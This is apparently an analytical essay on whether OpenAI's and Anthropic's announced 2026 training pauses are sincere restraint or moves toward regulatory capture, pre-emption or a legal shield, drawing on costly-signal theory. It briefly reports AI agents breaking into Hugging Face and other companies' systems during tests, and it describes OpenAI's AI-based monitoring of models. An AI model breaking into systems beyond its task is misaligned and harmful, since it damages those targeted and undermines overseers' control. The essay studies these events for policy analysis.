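Sacks made his fullest statement on 13 September, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that they had a duopoly at the frontier, so they needed neither a new approval regime nor an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Slowing down without conditions would earn them goodwill, he said, but if they demanded their preferred rules in return, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". The libertarian magazine Reason made the same argument a day later in *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026).

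The companies partly passed the test Sacks had set. A week after he set it, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, and in November Anthropic put off pretraining, both without waiting for a law. But Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in the same essay as his list of legislative requests, so a critic could still treat the delay as a way to promote the legislation.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains how regulation might help the companies that ask for it. An audit costs roughly the same whatever the size of the firm, so a large company can easily afford one and a start-up may not. The column's strongest evidence is Amodei's remark that, for antitrust reasons, it would help to have the government mediate talks between the companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in October, accepts that he may have some benevolent intentions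 but still expects his proposals to produce a cartel. Both articles also object to METR, a research organisation that Amodei named as a possible evaluator, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

According to Olson, Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley make the related argument that a slowdown brokered by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Townhall puts the best closed models about four months ahead of Meta's open ones, which anyone can download and modify, and expects that lead to disappear unless Washington preserves it.

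A pause freezes a company's lead only if its rivals slow down too. A company that stops alone for six weeks can lose up to six weeks of its lead, though it loses less if its rivals learn by copying its models, since they then have less to copy. The freezing argument is therefore a serious objection to a compulsory or coordinated slowdown, but a weak explanation of why OpenAI or Anthropic would pause alone.

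Amodei had answered the charge of regulatory capture in August, claiming that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or applied only to the most capable models. Such exemptions protect small start-ups, but a start-up about to reach the frontier would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious rival. Kahn replies that regulation and competition often coexist. Large restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small ones do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants.

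Economists who are usually suspicious of regulation also doubted the diagnosis. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, agreed with his fellow blogger Alex Tabarrok that the standard model of regulatory capture does not apply here. Townhall's historical example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, suggests a possible reason. The board regulated American airlines and approved no new trunk carrier in 40 years. An industry can win that kind of protection slowly and with little public attention, through an agency's routine decisions. Amodei asked for rules in a widely read essay, before Congress had created an agency to capture, and attracted hostile scrutiny within a day.

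Cowen thinks Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe the world would be better off if their own company won the race, so both altruism and ambition give them reason to try to win. On this view, they believe their own warnings but worry even more about somebody else winning.

Capture is also hard to prove. The legal scholar Engstrom (2013) points out that it is usually defined as policy diverted from the public interest towards an industry's, so proving it requires showing what the rules would have been without the industry's influence. A critic of an AI rule would need to show that it burdened newcomers and that a lighter one would have made people equally safe. Klement's *Regulatory capture is real* summarises work by Alan Crane and Andrew Koch on American industries between 1980 and 2020. They found that companies under stricter regulation had lower stock-market valuations on average,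 but that the relationship reversed where people moved back and forth between the regulator and the industry. This is a correlation, but it suggests that Sacks's critics and his supporters should both care who would work at a "DMV for AI".

### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay. Brian Roemmele, a technology entrepreneur, called it a story for the stock-market listing, in which a responsible company invites investors to pay extra for safety. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал quoted him alongside investors who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow and was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market.

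*Pacing the AI frontier* (2026), an editorial in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, was harsher, calling the executives' appeals "little more than performative virtue signalling". This is close to an accusation of safety-washing, which means presenting ordinary or self-serving conduct as a safety measure to gain trust. The editorial's evidence was that the executives spoke up only after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that spread around the world. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, also noticed that fierce rivals had agreed within days of a public scare, but he declined to say that anyone had staged it.

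Kinzinger also made a different argument about money. He wrote that Altman's earlier predictions of vast job losses were a message to investors not to miss the boom. On this account the danger advertises the product, because anything that can upend the world must be powerful. Roemmele's argument, by contrast, depends on the company seeming safe. An investor might well want a powerful product from a careful company, but each message can also weaken the other. Townhall cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's filing would list the backlash against AI as a risk to the business. In MyJoyOnline, the computer scientist Wendy Hall asked who would invest in a company that says it will bring about human extinction.

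In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects all of these stories. He argues that experts with no ties to the big AI companies are just as worried, and that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear to sell shares. It is not much help in explaining the timing of a particular announcement, because people can act on a long-held belief when it is profitable to do so.

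The timing of Anthropic's one pretraining delay does not fit the sales theory well. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the listing, when the new shareholders had already paid. The September essay and the promise of embedded evaluators came before the sale and could have helped it. The company and its staff presumably still had reason to care about the share price after the listing, so the timing doesn't rule out a financial motive. Better evidence of that motive would be marketing for the offering in which bankers or executives presented restraint to investors as a reason to pay more.

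In September Altman suggested that OpenAI might postpone its own public offering because of safety concerns. MyJoyOnline gives two readings of this. OpenAI may have been taking responsibility for public safety, or it may have realised that investors would pay less for a product that people thought was lethal. Critics who see greed in both Anthropic's decision to list and OpenAI's possible delay need evidence beyond the decisions themselves.

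### Self-regulation and the threat of law

While Sacks accused the companies of wanting regulation, others suspected them of trying to avoid it. Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, wrote that Amodei's proposals could be an effort to pre-empt government regulation. She pointed to growing pressure in Congress, local opposition to data centres, and state laws such as California's. Companies that can show voluntary standards and friendly evaluators may persuade legislators that compulsory standards are unnecessary. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wanted regulation but did not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

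Ramos nevertheless welcomed the call for a pause. She thought governments should use the time to build public oversight, with their own experts and an independent institution, and that a pause called by a government would not arouse the same mistrust. She objected to companies deciding how much risk everyone else should accept, even if every executive were sincere. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* supports her objection by arguing that self-regulation can fail under competitive pressure, as it did when Boeing, trying to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max.

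The capture and pre-emption charges seem to conflict, but a company could be guilty of both, since it might want a mild national law that blocked stricter ones. OpenAI's stated position that month fit both charges less well. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), the company supported mandatory national safety requirements and said it would continue to back state legislation.

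Politicians could use the companies' promises as a reason not to legislate, whatever the companies intended. On 15 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said AI companies could regulate themselves. The White House accord, which followed two weeks later, fits Ramos's suspicion better than any of the pauses, because it gave the government an agreement to cite without requiring anyone to stop.

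The new Congress should provide a better test of the pre-emption theory. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Democrats, who won the midterm elections in November, plan AI bills for January. One would have independent experts test leading models against safety standards and set rules on when companies are liable for harm. If the companies cite their pauses, or the accord, as reasons to reject such bills, Ramos will have been right to worry. The theory will look weaker if they support tests that their own models might fail.

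### Liability after the hacking incidents

Sacks also thought the companies had a simpler reason to slow down. They could face enormous compensation claims if one of their models enabled a severe cyberattack, and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably. He wrote that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it was "simply good business" to give up some power in exchange for reliability.

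This may well be true, and the pause could still be real. Liability law is supposed to make careful conduct cheaper than careless conduct, so a company that stops a risky training run for fear of being sued is doing what legislators would hope. Sacks himself preferred liability to an approval regime. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe had already chosen liability and that its strict rules would start on 9 December. Both a worried lawyer and a worried safety researcher would have wanted to start with the training environments that the companies stopped using in the summer.

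A more damaging charge is that companies want regulation because it would protect them legally. *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI*, a *Las Vegas Review-Journal* editorial in the Times Leader, warned that government rules could protect companies from liability when their agents did something destructive. Sacks likewise accused companies of seeking an approval process that would override product liability. Townhall observed that Amodei's September essay did not discuss product liability.

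An omission from an essay is weak evidence for the shield theory, and the editorial doesn't cite a company proposal for legal immunity either. Still, a company whose model had passed an official test would probably mention that in court. The text of a bill would settle the question more easily than an executive's motives would. It would support the shield theory if it protected approved models from lawsuits, especially if the companies had asked for that protection, but not if it required testing and left injured people free to sue.

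### What counts as slowing down

Ed Zitron, who runs the research firm EZ Primary Research, told MyJoyOnline in September, "Nobody has given a substantive explanation of what 'slowdown' means." He was equally unimpressed by the promises of outside monitors and international coordination. He thought a true halt would do the companies some harm. If they stopped training, he said, their profit margins might improve, but Chinese laboratories would distil their ageing products by training cheaper models on those products' answers.

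Altman explained that week that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News. Outsiders cannot observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have developed its models, so almost any rate of progress is consistent with this promise, including the rate the company had planned all along.

Zitron's objection applies much less to pauses with a stated scope, such as OpenAI's 11-day halt and Anthropic's pretraining delay. Either company's account could be false, but both are specific enough that an insider or inspector could contradict them with staff testimony or computing logs showing that the work had continued under another name.

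Cowen suggested watching how much the companies spend on compute, meaning the chips and data centres used for AI. In mid-September he saw the race for compute intensifying despite the talk of a pause. Spending is a useful check on the promise to pace development over several years, but it is less useful for judging a pause of a few weeks, because companies commit to data centres long in advance and need them to serve existing customers.

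### Containment, as seen from Beijing and Washington

On 16 September the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). In it, Chinese experts said that American executives who wanted to slow down and American officials who refused both aimed to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that US companies had grown nervous as they watched Chinese models improve quickly. He predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage.

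In his essay proposing a slowdown, Amodei also asked Washington to tighten export controls on advanced chips and act against Chinese laboratories' distillation of American models. His plan began with coordination among companies in democratic countries, although he also wanted an eventual agreement that included China. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that Amodei wanted the United States to stay ahead while it slowed down.

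That explains the export controls better than the pauses. Washington can restrict chips without asking any American company to stop training, and an American pause by itself gives Chinese developers time to catch up. Ma's prediction was also too sweeping if OpenAI's account of its September pause is accurate. The broader theory is hard to test because Qi's experts count both slowing down and refusing to slow down as evidence of containment. The experts would have a stronger case if American companies proposed limits for Chinese developers but not for themselves, or resumed at full speed once export controls had tightened.

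American officials have been just as suspicious of China's proposals. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Three days earlier, the White House had published its AI Action Plan, which called for countering Chinese influence in international AI governance bodies, so the suspicion predated this offer. Sacks said in August 2026 that China would not adopt the constraints Amodei wanted for American companies, and in September that it was very unlikely to join a global agreement.

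Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher quoted by Qi, complained that Americans always assume other countries will treat them as they would treat others. His fellow experts in the same article made much the same assumption about Americans. Kahn offers a small piece of evidence against the Americans' assumption, noting that China's rules on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content are already stricter than those in the United States. Rules that bind a country's own companies are better evidence of its willingness to regulate than a proposal for a new international body, which requires little of its sponsor. But labelling rules do not limit how capable a model may become, so they do not show whether Beijing would accept a slowdown.

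## The case that announced pauses are real restraint

Some of the people who accepted the 2026 pauses had no obvious reason to flatter the companies. Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 when she was on OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign, according to Axios. She argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, rather than delaying for a fixed period, so two weeks could be enough if OpenAI finished the repairs it had stopped for.

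Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He said that without a pause even more of its researchers would leave. OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics and its head of safety systems, among others, though they may have left for other reasons. Freedman's explanation is partly about self-interest, but it still supports the companies' credibility, because a pause meant to keep worried researchers has to satisfy people who can see whether the work has stopped.

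The timing of Anthropic's summer pause also suggests that it was real restraint. Axios reports that in mid-August the company was insisting that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. On 31 August it disclosed that it had stopped using some training environments for several weeks, a period that probably overlapped with those statements. Both claims can be true, because halting some environments is not the same as pausing a model. But a company that wanted publicity for its restraint would hardly have started by saying that a pause was unnecessary.

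### What the companies say they gave up

In its August announcement, OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure. According to Forlini, outside experts estimated that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate leaves out the delayed research, which was probably the larger loss.

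OpenAI's new monitoring uses other AI systems to watch a model's activity and alert staff to suspicious behaviour. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Forlini reports that the new controls add about 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI itself says only that they add roughly 20 percent of the inference computing that it monitors, with large variations between tasks. An RL run uses computing both for inference, while the model attempts its tasks, and for adjusting the model's weights. If monitored inference made up half of a run's computing, the monitoring would add about 10 percent to the whole. No outsider has published a check of OpenAI's figure.

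Customers can see some of the other sacrifices. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and warned in *Path to Astra* that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Customers can also see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not arrive in October, although they cannot tell how close it was to being ready or how much OpenAI would have earned from it.

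Apart from the pretraining delay, the largest sacrifice Anthropic claims is moving engineers to safety and security. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the first few dozen came mainly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams, and the more than 100 who are following them include some senior technical leaders. These engineers make new models more capable, so moving them slows that work, whereas hiring extra security staff would not. Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Amodei, and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. A company would want much of this security work anyway to protect its property from theft.

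Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that smaller-scale research would continue during the six-week pretraining delay and make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report. That claim previously rested on a hostile write-up. Amodei said that holding models back, both internally and commercially, had led to "costly delays". But Anthropic released updates to its leading Mythos and Fable models in the months before the essay, so the cost depends on which models it counts as new. Amodei had earlier told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months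 because it was unsure the model was safe.

Almost all of these figures come from the companies. The main outside measurement, of Anthropic's speed, comes from the evaluation group METR, which reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. The estimate also means that Anthropic was speeding up until shortly before it announced the delay, and METR did not verify the delay itself.

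### Whether a false pause would leak

Jacob Young, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about the announcement, expected that "someone would whistleblow" if Anthropic had invented its delay and was secretly pretraining the next model. Another commenter, Afterimage, thought a fake pause would sacrifice Anthropic's reputation for a very minor gain, and expected Amodei to risk that only in the last few months before superintelligence, when the gain would be far larger.

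Many people would know about such a lie. Pretraining a frontier model occupies a great many chips for weeks, so the researchers running it would know, as would the engineers who maintain the chips and the colleagues who wanted to use them. If each of 100 people had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing the secret, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. With ten people, it is about 10 percent. Real colleagues do not decide independently, because they share loyalties and often own shares in the company, but a secret is still harder to keep when more people know it.

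Employees of these companies do talk. In November, Axios drew on more than two dozen sources to describe the fears inside Anthropic and OpenAI about their unreleased models (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Earlier in the autumn, someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses at length.

What they may lawfully reveal is more limited. Confidentiality agreements generally stop staff from giving a training schedule to a reporter. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they tell the authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. A secret training run might be neither. Securities law probably offers more protection, because a false statement about Anthropic's next model could mislead its shareholders. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements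 to stop people from reporting possible fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An employee could therefore give the evidence to a regulator with some legal protection, but the public might not hear about it for a long time.

OpenAI used to be stricter about keeping people quiet. Until 2024, it asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. It updated its whistleblower policy in early 2026, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*.

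Whistleblowers have come forward in some comparable cases but not in others. In 2021, Frances Haugen gave the SEC and the *Wall Street Journal* thousands of pages she had copied from Facebook's internal research, which showed that the company knew of harms it played down in public. Volkswagen engineers fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and the fraud lasted for years. The first public evidence came from outside researchers who measured the exhaust on the road.

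AI companies have also kept secrets for longer than six weeks. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a test in May, but Google didn't disclose this until 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired, according to KTVU. Anthropic had a project to buy and scan enormous numbers of books, and an internal document said, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Transformer notes that the *Washington Post* eventually described the project. A disclosure that took four months, as Google's did, would come too late to expose a six-week pause while it lasted.

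A company could also mislead the public without a secret training run. A commenter named Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. In that case most employees would see pretraining stop as Amodei had said and would have nothing to report. Only the few people who set the original schedule would know whether November had ever been a realistic date. The risk of a leak makes an invented pause unlikely, but it does little to stop a company from presenting a convenient gap in its schedule as a sacrifice.

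### Slowing down without stopping

A sincere company needs a use for the time it gains. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. Amodei thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is much shorter, and is more plausible as time to finish particular jobs, such as protecting the model weights.

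Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also explains why he would rather stay near the front. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that while a leading company has more influence over its rivals, it also speeds up the whole field.

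RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, used rough numbers to explain why stopping alone could be a mistake. Suppose the development of very powerful AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the careful company leads and a 60% chance if another company does. If the careful company stops and another takes its place, the chance of disaster doubles from 20% to 40%, so a company that honestly feared disaster would keep going.

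That calculation assumes the careful company is certain to lead if it continues. If it has only an even chance of leading, continuing gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, still better than 0.6.

A short delay can make sense on the same reasoning. If six weeks of safety work raised the careful company's figure from 0.8 to 0.82 but cut its chance of leading from 100 to 95 percent, the overall chance of a good outcome would be 0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.6, or about 0.81, slightly better than without the delay. If the delay cut the chance of leading to 85 percent, the result would be about 0.79, and the company would do better not to wait. These inputs are invented, but someone reasoning this way could sincerely want to slow down for six weeks and refuse to stop for a year.

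The case for continuing is much weaker if the companies are similar. With 0.8 for the careful company and 0.78 for its rival, stopping alone loses at most two percentage points. Staying in the race could easily do that much harm by making everyone else hurry, which is the effect Amodei admits.

Stopping alone might also persuade others to stop. Suppose a general halt would raise the chance of a good outcome to 0.9, and rivals would join with probability *q*. Stopping then gives a chance of 0.9*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*), which is better than 0.8 if *q* is more than two-thirds. If the rival's figure is 0.78 instead of 0.6, *q* only has to exceed one-sixth. Two companies with the same fears can therefore make opposite choices in good faith if one expects its rivals to join a halt and the other is nearly sure they would carry on.

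Each company also makes its own risk estimates, and people tend to trust themselves. Afterimage guessed that Amodei puts the risk of catastrophe very low, possibly below 1 percent, if Anthropic reaches superintelligence first with him in charge. If OpenAI's leaders feel the same way about OpenAI, both companies will conclude that continuing is safest, and at least one will be wrong about which company is more careful.

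### The demand that they do more

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei announced the November delay amid growing criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic had once counted as its closest ally. Many of these critics object because they believe the companies are worried. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's pauses "a good first step" but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. He added that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

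Others object to the companies building frontier models at all. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), the technology editor Reed Albergotti wrote that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". He also quoted the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were genuinely concerned and called the company hypocritical for that reason. Shapira argued that a safety-minded company building AI makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists several criticisms of July's *Pacing the Frontier* letter as having merit, including the complaint that the industry could in theory stop the work itself.

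Shakeel Hashim made a similar complaint about Amodei's policies in Transformer in January. Amodei believed powerful AI might be only a year or two away, yet he wanted to begin with laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and add binding rules later. California's disclosure law had passed almost three years after ChatGPT launched, so there might be no time for a second step. Hashim warned that such timid proposals made it easy to dismiss the warnings as hype.

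By November Amodei was asking for much more, including powers for regulators to block training. He answered the demand that Anthropic act alone by saying that voluntary restraint would not bind anyone else. Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei also said that companies that comply with AI laws should remain liable for harm they cause, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules. Both positions would be odd for a company seeking a legal shield. However, the Anthropic bill that leaked in October would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Either the company changed its mind within weeks or it was willing to accept less in a bill than Amodei asked for in public.

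Mowshowitz, who supports many of the new measures, found no explanation in the November essay of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely. He also saw no reason to expect Amodei to notice if that changed, and then to stop. The comparison with rivals makes the promise to stop harder to believe, because it depends only on the gap between the two companies' chances of success. A company that put its own chance at 0.3 and its rival's at 0.1 would still have a reason to continue.

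Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. If he would, he is refusing to stop because of what others would do, and evidence about rivals could change his mind. If he would not, the danger of letting someone else lead is not his decisive reason for continuing, and he would have to defend his confidence that Anthropic can build the technology safely.

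## What the announcer gives up

Amodei could answer Mowshowitz's question either way and give up nothing, whether he meant it or not. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that are as easy to make when false as when true. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, gives the example of a player who sees how a coin has landed and a partner who has to guess, with both rewarded if the guess is right. The player has no reason to lie, so the partner can believe the message even though the player gave up nothing to send it.

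An AI company and its audience share only some of their interests. A company with no intention of slowing down would still like customers, legislators and rivals to think that it will, so it has reason to make the same announcement as a sincere company. It would be less willing to give something up to back the announcement. A costly signal is an act by which an insincere party would lose more than a sincere one, so it gives the audience some evidence of sincerity.

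How much a pause costs matters less than the difference between a company that values safety and one that does not. Suppose a pause costs a company 10 units in lost sales and research, and earns it 7 in goodwill. A company that cares nothing for safety would lose 3 by pausing, so it doesn't pause. A company that values the safety work it can do in the meantime at 6 would gain 3, so it pauses. If the goodwill rises to 12 because legislators or investors have begun to reward restraint, both companies pause, and the audience can't tell which one values safety, although the pause costs as much as before. Rosenstock calls a version of this problem "gamification", in which people who know that a signal brings rewards may send it without the conduct it used to indicate.

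Outsiders never know these sums, so they have to reason from rough probabilities. Suppose an audience thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a company is sincere, and that 80 percent of sincere companies and 60 percent of insincere ones would make a pause that gives up little. Of 100 such companies, 32 of the 40 sincere ones and 36 of the 60 insincere ones would pause. The chance that a pausing company is sincere is then 32 out of 68, or 47 percent, only slightly higher than before.

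Fewer companies of either kind will pause if they have to give up a lot to do it. If 60 percent of the 40 sincere companies and 10 percent of the 60 insincere ones still pause, 24 of the 30 that pause are sincere, and belief in a pausing company's sincerity rises to 0.80. These percentages are illustrative, but the result depends on their ratio. A sincere company is six times as likely as an insincere one to make this pause, compared with a third more likely to make a pause that gives up little.

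A more suspicious audience, which starts at 0.1, moves to 0.13 after the pause in which the company gives up little, and to 0.40 after the one in which it gives up a lot. That is only where the other audience began. Two people can therefore agree on how much a company gave up by pausing and still disagree about the company, because they started with different opinions of it.

A company that doesn't make a costly pause may still be sincere. In the example, 40 percent of sincere companies don't make one, perhaps because they cannot afford to. Rosenstock notes that expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success. An audience that starts with a 0.4 probability that a company is sincere should lower it to about 0.23 if it sees no costly pause.

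### Four ways of paying

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It sorts costly signals into four kinds, following political scientist Kai Quek's 2021 scheme. James Fearon described two of them, tying hands and sunk costs, in 1997. The kinds differ in when the announcer bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost. The paper is about governments, but an AI pause can involve all four kinds.

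A company that ties its hands suffers only if it breaks its promise. It usually makes the promise in public, which exposes it to audience costs, the penalties that voters, customers, staff or other states impose for going back on a promise. If Anthropic had secretly begun pretraining in December, it could have lost employees and customers when this was discovered. It had also made a more binding promise in its share prospectus of 26 October. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's sceptical blog post, the prospectus said that the company had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, a more serious risk than the embarrassment that mostly follows from one in an essay. For this reason the blogger believes that Anthropic did postpone something, despite doubting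 nearly everything else about the delay.

Patell and Guest point out that a tied-hands commitment depends on an audience that wants to punish the announcer for breaking it. American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country gained by it. Shareholders might be equally forgiving if Anthropic restarted early and its next model sold well, though the company's safety researchers would probably mind more.

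The announcer cannot recover sunk costs, whatever it does next. Fearon's standard example is mobilising troops in a crisis, which costs money immediately, although it also makes a later war easier to win. For an AI company, sunk costs include the computing it loses while chips sit idle and the sales it loses by holding a model back. OpenAI cannot recover the research its staff would have done during its 11-day pause in September.

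Patell and Guest consider sunk costs a poor way to demonstrate restraint. A state that means to dominate others gains even more from their trust than a peaceful state does, so it will accept the same losses and wait. An AI company that planned to race ahead once its rivals had relaxed might likewise think a six-week pause worthwhile. The argument is weaker in ordinary commerce, where a deceptive company can expect its pause to bring some goodwill and lighter regulation rather than world domination. For most of the 2026 pauses, sunk costs probably do distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones to some extent.

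Installment costs are those the announcer keeps paying after the announcement. In Quek's example of a military base in an allied country, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Nolan reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work "indefinitely". OpenAI's new monitoring uses extra computing in every run it covers. Both expenses resemble installment costs while they last, but Quek's category covers costs that fall due whatever the signaller does later. A company can quietly move engineers back to model-building or switch off a monitor.

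A reducible cost is one that the announcer pays at the start and may later recover. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters to show that it is ready to fight. It spends the money at once and recovers some of the value, in lives and property saved, only if war comes. Patell and Guest propose a version in which the announcer gets its money back for good behaviour. An AI company could place a billion dollars with a trustee and lose it if the company broke its pause. They consider such schemes among the more promising costly signals, since a deposit works even if nobody is angry about the breach. But the deposit has to be larger than the profit from cheating, and there is little precedent for one. None of the companies is known to have offered a deposit in 2026.

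A pause can be credible without hurting the announcer. Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which make the forbidden act difficult or impossible. Suppose Anthropic had leased its pretraining chips to unrelated customers until January. The rent would have made the pause cheaper, but a sceptic would have had more reason to believe Anthropic, because it could not have trained a model on chips that somebody else was using.

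### A halt at a convenient moment

Each of these losses depends on what the announcer would otherwise have done. In 1958 the Soviet Union and the United States each stopped testing just after a large test series of their own, when their laboratories would have needed time to study the results anyway.

Large pretraining runs also follow a period of preparation, when researchers gather and clean data, test their methods on small models and wait for enough chips. A company can announce a pause during this period and keep preparing, so it loses only the part of the pause that remains after its preparations are finished. If Anthropic's next model was ready to train in November, a six-week pause delayed it by six weeks. If the model needed four more weeks of preparation, the pause delayed it by two weeks, and if it was not going to be ready before January, the pause did not delay it at all.

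Tech Trenches stresses that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the November date before the company said it had abandoned that date. The blogger also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the model it postponed would have earned nothing for some time. That is a fair point about this quarter's revenue, but it doesn't show that the November date was false, since companies commonly prepare one model while selling another.

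Amodei's essay left open whether Anthropic invented the story afterwards to explain a late model. The October prospectus shows that it didn't, because Anthropic chose the delay before it sold its shares and before the month in which the run was due to start. Investors had also seen the delay listed among the company's risks before they bought, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic withheld it until after they had paid. But the prospectus, at least as Tech Trenches quotes it, doesn't show how far preparations had got.

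A delay might also be involuntary. In August, Siegler (2026) listed the explanations cynics were likely to offer for the slowdown at the leading laboratories in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* The companies might want to shut out competitors, cut runaway spending before they sold shares, or hide a shortage of computing capacity. He thought it was also possible that they feared losing control of what they were building.

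Chinese companies provided examples of forced delay in November. Tencent said that its next model would be late, and Z.AI had reportedly postponed a release because of new American chip restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Nobody took either delay for restraint. But if Tencent had called its delay a safety pause, its customers would have seen the same delay.

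A shortage of chips can even make a training pause profitable for a while. Chips that aren't training a new model can be used to run an old one for customers, so a company with more demand than capacity may earn more this quarter by postponing a training run. There is no public evidence that Anthropic did this, but its revenue was growing fast enough that it is reasonable to ask.

The table sets out the evidence that would help to tell these explanations apart. Most of it exists only inside the companies.

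| Explanation of the delay | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gap between runs | Similar intervals before earlier runs; data or software still unfinished on the planned start date | An approved start date, finished data and reserved chips, all from before the decision to wait |
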